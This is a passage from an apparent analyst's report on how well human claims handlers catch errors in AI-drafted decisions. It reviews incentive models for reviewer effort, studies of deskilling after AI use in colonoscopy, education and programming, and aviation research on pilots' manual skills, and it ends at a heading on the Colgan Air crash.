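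The analyst should start with a sample of the AI's own mistakes, sorted by type. The pilot may have produced one, or an experienced handler can find them by going through a few hundred drafts with care. Say that 30% are typing slips, 30% are facts from the wrong place in the file and 40% are misapplied policy terms. With the catching rates from Beck and colleagues,

d = 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.31 ≈ 0.60

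Errors will be much rarer in the office than in that experiment. Wolfe and colleagues found that when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets found fell by about a quarter, from 93% to 70%. Taking a quarter off 60% gives 45%. No one has shown that this effect carries over from searching images to reading claims, so 45% to 60% is a reasonable range to start from, and either end could be wrong. The published evidence doesn't support a multiplier for workload, but if handlers review far more drafts per day than they did in the pilot, the analyst should at least lean towards the bottom of the range. The analyst should later replace the range with the share of seeded errors that the insurer's own handlers catch.

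Participants in the experiments knew that someone was studying them, which probably made them more careful than a handler would be on an ordinary workday. But the physicians' patients were fictitious, so no one would suffer from a bad diagnosis, which probably made the physicians less careful.

The estimate also has to be updated when the AI changes. If an upgrade eliminates every slip and every misplaced fact but leaves the misapplied terms, d falls from 60% to 31% even though the handlers check exactly as before. If the AI's original error rate (p) was 1%, 10,000 drafts contained 100 errors, and handlers missed 40 of them. After the upgrade, the same number of drafts contains 40 errors, and handlers miss about 28. The insurer is better off, although its error-catching rate has roughly halved. Reporting d without p would make this look like a failure of oversight.

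### Paying people to pay attention

Reviewers partly choose d, because careful checking takes effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this creates a "human-AI contracting paradox". As the AI gets more reliable, a reviewer who approves everything is right more often, so an employer who pays for correct results has to pay more to get reviewers to check carefully.

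*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. It assumes that the reviewer cares only about her pay and the effort that checking takes, that she knows how often the AI is wrong, and that her employer can't see how hard she is checking. It also assumes that payments can't be negative, so the employer can't fine her.

A simple case shows the mechanism. Let e be the reviewer's effort, from 0 to 1, and let it equal the share of AI errors she catches. Effort costs her e²/2, in pounds, so a full check is worth 50p of her trouble and a half-hearted one 12.5p. She earns a reward R for each correct output. The output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so her expected gain per draft is

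R × [1 − p(1 − e)] − e²/2

If R is the reward per correct draft and p is the AI's error rate, a little more effort raises the reviewer's expected pay at the rate Rp and costs her at the rate e, her current level of effort. She therefore stops at e = Rp. To sustain e = 0.5, the insurer has to pay £10 per correct draft when the AI is wrong 5% of the time and £100 when it is wrong 0.5% of the time, though her effort costs her only 12.5 pence in both cases. The £100 reward is absurd because the insurer pays it on nearly every draft, and the AI would have got nearly all of them right without her.

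Better-designed payment rules can lower the required payment. Yin and colleagues show that when pay rises linearly with accuracy, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p. For a risk-neutral reviewer under any rule based on accuracy alone, including spot checks of ordinary work and comparisons with colleagues' answers, they prove only that the payment must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. Both bounds go to infinity as p approaches zero, but the logarithm grows very slowly, so the theorem does not prove that every accuracy bonus becomes unaffordable at the error rates of today's systems.

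Their remedy is for the employer to plant errors in a small share, ρ, of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus, b, for each one she corrects. In the simple case, she now chooses e = ρb, which doesn't depend on the AI's natural error rate. With errors planted in 5% of drafts and a £10 bonus, she again chooses e = 0.5 and catches half of the planted errors, so the bonus costs the insurer an average of 25p per draft.

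| AI error rate (p) | Reward per correct draft needed for e = 0.5 | Minimum growth under any accuracy-based rule (5% = 1) | Average planted-error bonus per draft for e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £10 | 1.0 | £0.25 |
| 0.5% | £100 | 1.8 | £0.25 |
| 0.05% | £1,000 | 2.5 | £0.25 |

The scheme depends on reviewers being unable to tell planted errors from real ones. If the planted errors are all typing slips, handlers will mainly get better at finding typing slips. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that mixing known targets into visual search tasks, with feedback, reliably reduced misses, but the results suggest that the known targets have to resemble the real ones. The benefit seems to come from making targets feel more common, so planted errors may help even without a bonus. In a field experiment with 290 people labelling cell images, Epping and colleagues found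 that raising the share of cancerous cells among the feedback items from 20% to 50% reduced misses on the other items but increased false alarms.

The evidence that money changes how people check is less clear. Beck and colleagues offered £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants and saw no meaningful effect, perhaps because the prize was small or people were already trying. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026), 180 people classified distorted images with AI advice. A flat bonus for solving images independently slightly reduced accuracy, and many participants clicked "solve" and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money. A bonus that applied only when the AI was unsure raised accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on the images where people tend to beat the AI, but by only one point overall, and participants finished fewer images.

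### Who checks, and at what level of reliability

Bastani and Cachon's argument is about a typical reviewer. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who differ in how well they can spot AI errors. Each worker decides whether to do a task herself, give it to the AI and check the result, or give it to the AI and not check. A worker who is bad at spotting errors gains little from checking, so she skips it. Her employer can then end up with worse work than before the AI arrived, even without any bias or misjudgement on her part. Colleagues who check well become more valuable.

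The switch can also be sudden. In the model, a worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of work she delegates, so her best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. Two handlers of almost equal ability can therefore behave in opposite ways, and a slightly better AI can make one of them switch from writing every decision herself to approving drafts unread. Real people presumably switch less abruptly, but they differ widely in how many errors they catch. *Looks Fine to Me* found that advanced programmers caught 57% of silent defects and beginners caught 17%, though it tested only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. The insurer should estimate d separately for different groups of handlers, because an office average of 50% could mean that half of them catch nearly everything and the other half almost nothing.

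James Siderius, Rob Shumsky and Alva Taylor of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business add the loss of skill over time to a similar model. In the Tuck podcast episode *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, Shumsky and Taylor explain that the danger is greatest when the AI is usually right but not reliably so. People check an AI that is plainly bad, and they don't need to check a perfect one. When the AI is usually right, workers are tempted to pass its output along unchecked because they don't bear the full cost of errors. A better AI can then reduce the firm's profit, since the firm has to spend more to keep people attentive.

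This result is compatible with Bastani and Cachon's finding that the problem keeps getting worse as the AI approaches perfection. The cost of keeping a reviewer attentive keeps rising, but the harm an inattentive reviewer can do shrinks along with p, and at some point the firm may reasonably stop paying for the check.

### Conscience and liability

The reviewer in these models would approve a letter that wrongly refuses a family's claim if the effort of reading it outweighed her reward for doing so. Most claims handlers are more conscientious than that. Wharton warns in its summary that "professional norms alone are not enough" when AI rarely fails, but this conclusion comes more from the theory than from evidence about actual professionals.

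How much norms help depends on what people care about. Suppose the handler values each error she catches at m pounds, out of concern for the customer. In the simple case her effort becomes (R + m)p, which still falls toward zero as errors get rarer. If she instead takes satisfaction in checking properly, whether or not she finds anything, her effort is Rp + k, which falls only to k. A pharmacist who reads every label because that is how pharmacists work has a norm of this second type. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* offers some laboratory support, finding that motivated people missed fewer rare targets. A manager who doubles the handlers' queue may weaken such a norm, and none of the models includes that effect either.

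Liability motivates a reviewer by making her bear a loss when she misses an error. Huang and colleagues include a term for this loss, but Yin and colleagues rule it out by forbidding negative payments. If the handler pays a penalty F for a missed error and receives no reward, she chooses e = Fp, so at p = 0.5% the penalty has to be £100 to sustain e = 0.5. Like the reward, the penalty has to grow as the AI improves. But she pays it only when she misses an error, so it costs her an average of £0.25 per draft, and it costs the insurer nothing directly.

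Many missed errors never come to light. If only one in ten does, the penalty must be £1,000, and a handler who faces it may start rejecting sound drafts to protect herself, or find another job. For a doctor, whose registration may be at stake, the penalty F is already far larger than any bonus an employer would offer, so the models probably overstate how readily she would stop checking. A claims handler usually risks only an awkward conversation with her manager, so the models' account of the incentive problem probably fits a claims office better than a hospital.

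## Estimating how much unassisted skill is lost

The experiments on error-catching were mostly too short to show any loss of skill. To estimate how much skill handlers might lose over years of approving drafts, the analyst needs studies in which researchers switched the AI off and measured what people could still do. There are far fewer of these, and their results range from a loss of about a quarter to a small gain. Much of the variation seems to come from who took part, how they used the AI and how soon researchers tested them.

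### Two studies of colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI systems can analyse the same video and mark anything suspicious. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared procedures done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. The researchers told The Hospitalist that each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

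The patients before and after the AI arrived were different people, so differences between the groups could have affected the results. HMP Global Learning Network reports that in the study's statistical model, being 60 or older multiplied the odds of finding an adenoma by 3.6. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds were still lower after the AI arrived, with an odds ratio of 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change. However, the model could adjust only for factors that had been recorded. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections to the study, including that it didn't report withdrawal times, which are how long doctors spend looking while they draw the camera back out. If the doctors had started to hurry, the lower odds may reflect less careful checking rather than any loss of skill.

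Two other measures, the number of adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Advanced growths are less common, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in them, but that explanation is less convincing for adenomas per procedure. The detection rate also fell most at the centres where it had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors are vulnerable. Chance would also produce this pattern, since a centre that has just had an unusually good three months will probably do worse in the next three.

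A Norwegian trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.76 to 1.12). Three got worse and three got better. The small average fall may be partly due to a change in the patients. In the last phase, fewer had come for follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer, and doctors find polyps in about half of those patients.

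The Norwegian result is good evidence against a loss as large as the Polish one. If the experienced doctors' detection rate had fallen by six points, a trial of this size would have had about a 90% chance of detecting the fall. The result is weaker evidence that there was no loss, because the interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would lower a detection rate of 28.3% to about 23%. The Polish and Norwegian intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. If the true effect were the same in both countries, two estimates would differ by this much about 7% of the time.

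The studies also counted different growths, as the Norwegian one excluded any under 5 mm. AI mostly helps doctors find small growths, and in a randomised trial that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, the extra adenomas were mainly under 10 mm. If doctors came to rely on AI to find the smallest growths, the Polish study would detect the loss of skill and the Norwegian one would partly miss it. The loss would be real, but it would affect the growths least likely to become dangerous.

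Pedersen and colleagues favour an explanation based on timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some of their procedures, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so perhaps the effect fades once the AI is gone. The experienced Norwegian doctors did about 175 procedures each in the last phase, enough for the average to hide an early dip. If that's right, the Polish result is the better guide to fallback capacity, because handlers in an outage were using the AI the day before and have had no time to get back into practice.

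A simpler possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never became dependent on the AI. It made no measurable difference to them while they had it, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them. The seven less experienced doctors did benefit, finding polyps in 39.5% of procedures with AI compared with 31.9% before. After the AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which was no different from their starting rate once the model allowed for changes in the patients (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34). Their results are harder to interpret because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and trainees might have improved anyway in the average of 17 months since the first phase.

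### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, but most are very short. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems online and gave half of them a sidebar with GPT-5, which already had the solutions. After about ten minutes the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The control group also lost a sidebar, which contained worked examples, so that both groups had the same interruption. The AI group solved 71% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the control group.

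That was the second of three experiments and the most careful. The first found a larger gap, 57% against 74%, but the researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the practice problems, and weak participants with AI could use it to pass. The third tested reading comprehension and found 76% against 89%.

In all three experiments, the AI group also skipped more of the final problems, although the difference in the second could be chance. The extra skipping was about half as large as the gap in correct answers each time. Participants got the same pay whatever they scored, so they lost no money by giving up. A claims handler can't skip a claim the way participants could skip a problem, so some of this loss might never appear at work.

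The people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Asking for answers may not explain the gap, because the groups probably differed from the start, even though they had scored about the same on a short and easy pretest. Participants who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89%, well above the control group, which had no AI either, and having an AI available without using it doesn't improve anyone's skill with fractions. Liu and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't necessarily causal.

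Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, also used fractions, but their assistant offered only guidance unless someone explicitly asked for the full answer. Fewer than 40% of the participants with plain access to it ever asked. On the test afterwards, the plain-access group got 62% right, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The odds ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.42 to 1.51, which is too wide to confirm or contradict the loss that Liu and colleagues found.

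The experiment also showed some participants, chosen at random, messages about how much they had been relying on the AI and what that meant for their own practice. These participants asked for fewer full answers and did better on the test (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). The interval just includes no effect, so the result is promising but not firm. Awarding more points for solving problems with less help had no detectable effect. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once it was gone.

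### Learning a new skill

Larger losses appear when people use AI to learn something they couldn't do before. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave nearly a thousand high-school students one of two mathematics tutors built on GPT-4, or neither. The first tutor, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, the students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. The second tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely removed the later harm. The comparison between tutors is stronger than the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints, because the researchers decided who got which tutor.

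In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers on Trio, a Python library none of them had used. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz straight afterwards, without AI, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 marks out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The assisted group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

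Within the assisted group, people who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Those who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%, but only two people did this.

In this study's first pilot, 35% of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and stricter instructions only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers then changed platforms and checked screen recordings. Online experiments that rely on participants to report honestly whether they used AI may understate the loss of skill, because some of the "unassisted" participants use it.

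Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group three data science tasks outside their training. Consultants with ChatGPT scored 49, 20 and 17 percentage points higher on the tasks than those with ordinary online resources. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, there was no evidence that they knew more than the other group. They don't seem to have gained a skill from using ChatGPT, though they hadn't lost one.

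### Studies that found no harm

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,174 adults in Argentina diagnosed a business problem from several documents. Some participants had an AI assistant, which greatly improved their answers. Everyone then had to explain the cause of the problem and recall details of the case without AI. People who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't. Among participants with less education, they did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, and among those with more education the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

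This experiment is large and well designed, but its final questions were about the problem participants had just worked on. Someone who had read the AI's correct diagnosis could repeat it a few minutes later without being able to diagnose a new case. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the result as short-run carry-over rather than lasting skill. The result does show that participants took in at least some of what the AI had told them.

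The best evidence that unassisted skill can improve at work comes from a study of customer-support agents by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. When the software that suggested replies went down, for anywhere from a few minutes to a few hours, agents still finished chats faster than they had before they started using it. During outages one month after adoption, they worked at close to their old speed, but after three months they were clearly faster.

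The estimates are noisy, and outages may have coincided with unusual kinds of chat. One sign of this is that agents seemed to gain more during outages than on normal days, which is hard to believe. The only available measure was how long each chat lasted, which doesn't show whether agents solved the customer's problem. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a large loss of skill.

### Why the results differ

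Some of the results can be compared on a common scale, the change in unassisted performance relative to either people without AI or the same group before it had AI.

| Study | People and task | When tested | Without AI beforehand | After using AI | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Experienced doctors, colonoscopy | While still using AI for other procedures | 28.4% | 22.4% | −21% |
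| Pedersen and colleagues | Experienced doctors, colonoscopy | After giving up AI | 28.3% | 27.2% | −4%, not significant |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Adults, fractions | Immediately | 77% | 71% | −8% |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Adults, reading | Immediately | 89% | 76% | −15% |
| Maier, Schwabe and colleagues | Adults, fractions | Same session | 65% | 62% | −5%, not significant |
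| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers, new library | Same session | 67% | 50% | −25% |
| Bastani and colleagues | School students, mathematics | After losing access | not given | not given | −17% with ordinary chatbot, little with tutor |

The programmers and school students were still learning, so their results show failure to acquire a skill (never-skilling) rather than loss of one (deskilling). Experienced people have more skill to lose but also more to fall back on, and the only study that found a clear loss among them, the Polish one, is contested. The insurer can therefore apply the learners' results to its new recruits, but they are very little help in estimating what its veterans would lose.

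Effort probably explains part of the disagreement between Liu and colleagues, who found harm, and Cruces and colleagues, who didn't. The Argentine participants could earn vouchers worth up to about $18, depending partly on their answers to the final questions, so they had a reason to understand what the AI told them. Among those who got a lot of help from the AI, people who spent longer than average on the task handed in answers just as good as those from people who rushed. But on the final questions, the slower group scored 0.73 standard deviations above a baseline group that had spent little time and asked for little help, while the faster group scored only 0.07 above it. Because people chose how long to spend, other differences between them may explain the gap, though it remained after the researchers allowed for education, age and work experience.

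The customer-support results seem to show agents gaining unassisted skill instead of losing it. Agents who followed the AI's suggestions most closely kept the largest gains during outages, while those who mostly ignored the suggestions showed no improvement. An agent who sends a suggested reply sees the customer's reaction immediately, and can learn how good agents write from a few hundred such replies. Agents also stayed in practice by writing many replies themselves, because the software offered no suggestion in 30% to 40% of chats even when it was working, and they followed only 38% of the suggestions it did make.

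A claims handler who approves drafts gets less feedback and less practice. She rarely finds out whether a decision was right, and if every claim arrives with a draft, she never writes one from scratch. If the insurer's system left a third of claims for handlers to decide on their own, the customer-support study would be a much better guide to the skill they might lose.

### Minutes later or months later

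Suppose a claims handler decides 95% of claims correctly with the AI and 85% without it. The difference is how much accuracy the insurer would lose on her claims if the AI failed that day. It doesn't show that she has lost any skill, because she may have been at 85% before the AI arrived. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) calls this difference the tool-removal cost. To measure how using the AI affected people, it proposes comparing them with others who spent the same period differently, for example practising without AI. The test comes after a delay and uses new cases, so that temporary effects and memory of earlier cases don't distort the result.

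Hardly any of the experiments meet that standard. Most tested people in the same session, so applying their results to a workplace could overstate or understate the loss of skill. The results could overstate it because part of the immediate loss may be surprise or irritation at losing the tool, which would wear off by the next morning. They could understate it because ten minutes of missed practice is trivial compared with a year of it, and an analyst can't estimate the effect of a year by multiplying the effect of ten minutes.

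Studies of longer use are scarce and provide weaker evidence about cause. Trattner summarises work by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After adopting AI, students got higher marks for homework and lower marks in closed-book exams, and later did worse in entrance examinations. The students adopted AI at different times and the researchers did not assign it, so the estimates depend on assumptions about how the students would have done without it.

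Other results are more reassuring. Karny and colleagues found no loss of skill after people used AI in a decision-making task, and the meta-analysis of programming studies found no harm to learners on average, in courses that mostly lasted less than ten weeks. Okumura and colleagues found that unassisted detection rates in colonoscopies held steady over three years, but Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that time for reasons unrelated to AI. Pilots provide the longest record of what happens to working adults who stop doing a task by hand.

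### From doing the work to catching errors

Even a perfect measure of unassisted performance would not give the insurer its error-catching rate. To catch an error, a handler has to look in the right place and also know that what she sees there is wrong. As a rough formula,

d = a × k

where d is the error-catching rate, a is the share of the AI's errors that she looks at closely enough to notice, and k is the share of those that she recognises as errors. Careless checking lowers a, while lost skill mainly lowers k. Having her write decisions without AI gives some idea of k, but only some.

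Testing claims handlers without the AI may exaggerate the loss of oversight, because recognising a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer. A handler who has forgotten the wording of an exclusion may still notice that the AI's draft applies it strangely, especially if the draft quotes the policy. But a test on ordinary claims may also miss the worst of the loss. The AI's remaining errors are likely to be in unusual claims, and a handler could forget how those work while still deciding routine ones correctly.

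Shen and Tamkin provide the closest evidence. Their quiz had three kinds of question, and the gap between programmers who had used AI and those who hadn't was largest for debugging (finding out what is wrong with a piece of code) and smallest for reading code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which is presumably how they got better at debugging. If that holds elsewhere, the ability to catch errors could suffer more than general competence. But the researchers hadn't planned this comparison, the sample was small, and nobody had to review an AI's work on the quiz.

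Using AI can also give people a worse idea of where to look for its mistakes. After working with ChatGPT, the consultants were worse than their colleagues at guessing which problems it could solve, and Wiles and colleagues describe them as overconfident about this. That would lower a even in someone who had forgotten nothing.

A four-week study by Rani and colleagues, which Trattner summarises, comes closer to testing people's checking over time. Participants judged claims before, during and after conversations with an AI. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using the AI fell from week to week, and their accuracy before each session did not detectably improve. The study had no group without AI, so fatigue or harder claims could have caused the decline.

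Nobody seems to have tested how well experienced staff catch known errors in AI output before and after a year of working with AI, which would be the most relevant experiment. *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that skill matters, since its advanced programmers caught far more silent defects than its beginners. But years of experience separated the groups, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when an expert gets 10% worse.

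The same percentage decline in skill adds more missed errors for a good checker than for a weak one. If a handler who catches 90% of errors becomes 10% less effective, she catches 81%, and the number she misses nearly doubles, from 10 in every 100 to 19. If a colleague who catches 45% declines by the same proportion, he misses about 60 in every 100 instead of 55.

### A range for the claims office

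The two colonoscopy studies are almost the only evidence on experienced handlers. Weighting their results by precision gives an odds ratio of about 0.84, which would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 25%, a relative loss of 12%. The two studies measured different things in different conditions, and if the true effect varies between hospitals, the uncertainty around this average includes no loss. A reasonable starting range is therefore 0 to 20%, with 10% as a middle case. The upper half of the range is more relevant to an outage, because the Polish doctors were still using AI when the researchers measured their unassisted work.

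New recruits need a separate estimate. The experiments with learners suggest a shortfall of 15% to 25% when people can take the AI's answer, and little or none when they have to work to reach it. All of those experiments were short and none involved claims, so these figures are a scenario to test rather than a forecast.

To see what this does to error-catching, return to the AI's mistakes in the claims office, of which 30% were typing slips, 30% were facts from the wrong place in the file and 40% were misapplied policy terms. Handlers who have forgotten some of the policy can still spot a mistyped amount, so the loss should apply only to the last group. The catching rate of 31% for that group came from online workers who had just met the rules. Suppose that trained handlers catch 70%. Then

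d = 0.3 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.77 + 0.4 × 0.70 ≈ 0.76

and handlers miss 24 of every 100 errors, before any allowance for how rare errors are. If they become 10% worse at recognising misapplied terms, they miss 27. If they become 20% worse, they miss 30. The 70% is an assumption, and so is the idea that error-catching declines in step with unassisted performance.

The analyst should also avoid counting the same loss twice. Some of the Polish decline may have come from reduced attention, which the lower catching rates for bored or hurried reviewers already cover. If she used the bottom of the 45% to 60% range for that reason, she should deduct less than the full 20% for lost skill. These studies also don't show whether a loss of 10% in the first year becomes 20% in the second or stops there, and the evidence from AI doesn't yet provide the rate needed for an equation of how skill fades.

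## What aviation shows about autopilots and pilots' skills

Airline pilots have supervised reliable automation for decades, far longer than anyone has reviewed AI drafts. Researchers have switched the automation off in simulators to see what pilots can still do, and a US regulator has compared the cost of extra training with the accident losses it might prevent. This work shows which skills last, how much recent practice matters, and how to value a rare failure, but it doesn't give the insurer's analyst a yearly rate of skill loss.

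### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) explained why automation can make its human supervisors both more important and less capable. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft.

The argument begins with a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators keep whatever the designer couldn't automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

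Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge expected the finer points of manual control, such as how hard to push and when, to suffer most. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely need. An operator who used to run the plant well may be a novice again after years of monitoring automatic control. But he takes over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant every day did. He also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone who takes over suddenly doesn't have that time.

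Bainbridge cited experiments showing that people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. If the company automated a decision because the computer decides better than a person can, the operator has no sound basis for overruling it and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

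Bainbridge also anticipated never-skilling. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had mostly learned by running them manually, and their successors would not have that experience. She concludes that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. She advised against making the machine fail more often to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. It is reasonable to worry about this when planting errors in AI drafts too, though an insurer can reduce the risk by telling handlers that some errors are planted.

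### Steering and thinking

Bainbridge offered little evidence about how fast skills fade. In a classic 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained people to fly by instruments. After four months without flying, the trainees could still scan the instruments and work the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of the flight.

Airline pilots, by contrast, fly constantly but leave much of the work to computers. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 volunteers who flew Boeing 747-400s for US airlines and had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours. Each spent about five hours on the experiment, much of it in a NASA simulator. A second pilot working with the researchers carried out the volunteers' instructions but gave no advice.

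The pilots could mostly still fly by hand. They descended towards the airport without the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to steer. They strayed more than 300 feet from 5 of 48 assigned altitudes and more than 10 knots from 7 of 48 assigned speeds. With the autopilot on, they strayed that far from 1 altitude and 4 speeds, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all these aids switched off.

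The pilots did worse at the mental side of flying. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along the route, and asked them to navigate with older equipment. In a separate test, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced three faults.

| Task | Pilots who went wrong |
|---|---|
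| Tuning the navigation radio | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Recognising the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |
| Diagnosing a faulty altimeter | 3 of 16 |
| Diagnosing a faulty heading indicator | 7 of 16 |
| Avoiding a stall warning when all airspeed readings were false | 15 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the navigation test without a significant error. The others had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next. The radio result suggests that they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment.

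When an instrument failed, nearly all of the pilots said aloud that something was wrong. But five didn't compare the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Someone reviewing an AI's work can fail in the same way if she senses that a letter is odd but approves it without looking up the policy. When the airspeed readings were false, half of the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, while the other half had between four and 13.

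Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% of the time when they flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by closely following what the automation does. That may be right, but easily distracted pilots would also do worse on the test even if they had lost no skill.

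The study had no comparison group and no earlier test of the same pilots, so it couldn't measure how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had been trained thoroughly in the older navigation method early on but hadn't practiced it recently, which makes deskilling the most likely explanation for those errors. Recent practice didn't seem to help with instrument faults. Pilots who had rehearsed puzzling readings in their airline's training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures.

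### Three landings a month

Other researchers have compared pilots who get different amounts of practice. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested 27 long-haul captains and 30 short-haul first officers. The captains had about 15,000 flying hours each, more than four times as many as the first officers. But long-haul pilots make few landings, and the captains had made an average of only 3.4 in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers.

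The autopilot failed during an approach to Munich, and the pilots had to land by hand without a flight director. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) went outside the limits for a pilot's licence at some point. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time, but the more detailed measurements are much stronger evidence of a difference. The captains' average error in following the approach path was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically.

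The airline rostered nearly all the pilots for the test after a random draw, so the study mostly avoided the problem of confident pilots volunteering. But the captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft.

Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016) then studied 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both long-haul and short-haul routes, so it could separate the effects of seniority and practice. Route type was the strongest predictor of accuracy, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours or the time since flight school. Ebbatson and colleagues had similarly found that manual flying in the weeks before a test mattered more than total career hours. The pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes, but it seems unlikely that experience alone protects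 a skill if the captains with 15,000 hours did worse.

These results seem to contradict the finding by Casner and colleagues that manual flying holds up well, but much of the difference is probably in the measurements. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, whereas the German studies recorded small ones continuously. A pilot can become less precise and still stay within 300 feet of his altitude, and about three-quarters of the long-haul captains stayed within the licence limits throughout. Bainbridge had predicted this kind of loss of precision.

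Some other results are worse. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, reported that 30 airline pilots performed below the licence standard when they flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. Haslbeck and colleagues note that pilots in Gillen's research also overrated their own skills. This gives an insurer another reason not to rely on asking its handlers whether they are still in practice.

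Pilots may also avoid practice even when their airline allows it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade report, says some don't fly by hand because they fear triggering an alert in the system that monitors their flights. It also says that 30% of pilots at one large airline used the rudder excessively after switching off the autopilot during an approach. Without a figure for pilots who fly by hand more often, it's impossible to tell how much of that comes from automation.

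### The crash of Colgan Air flight 3407

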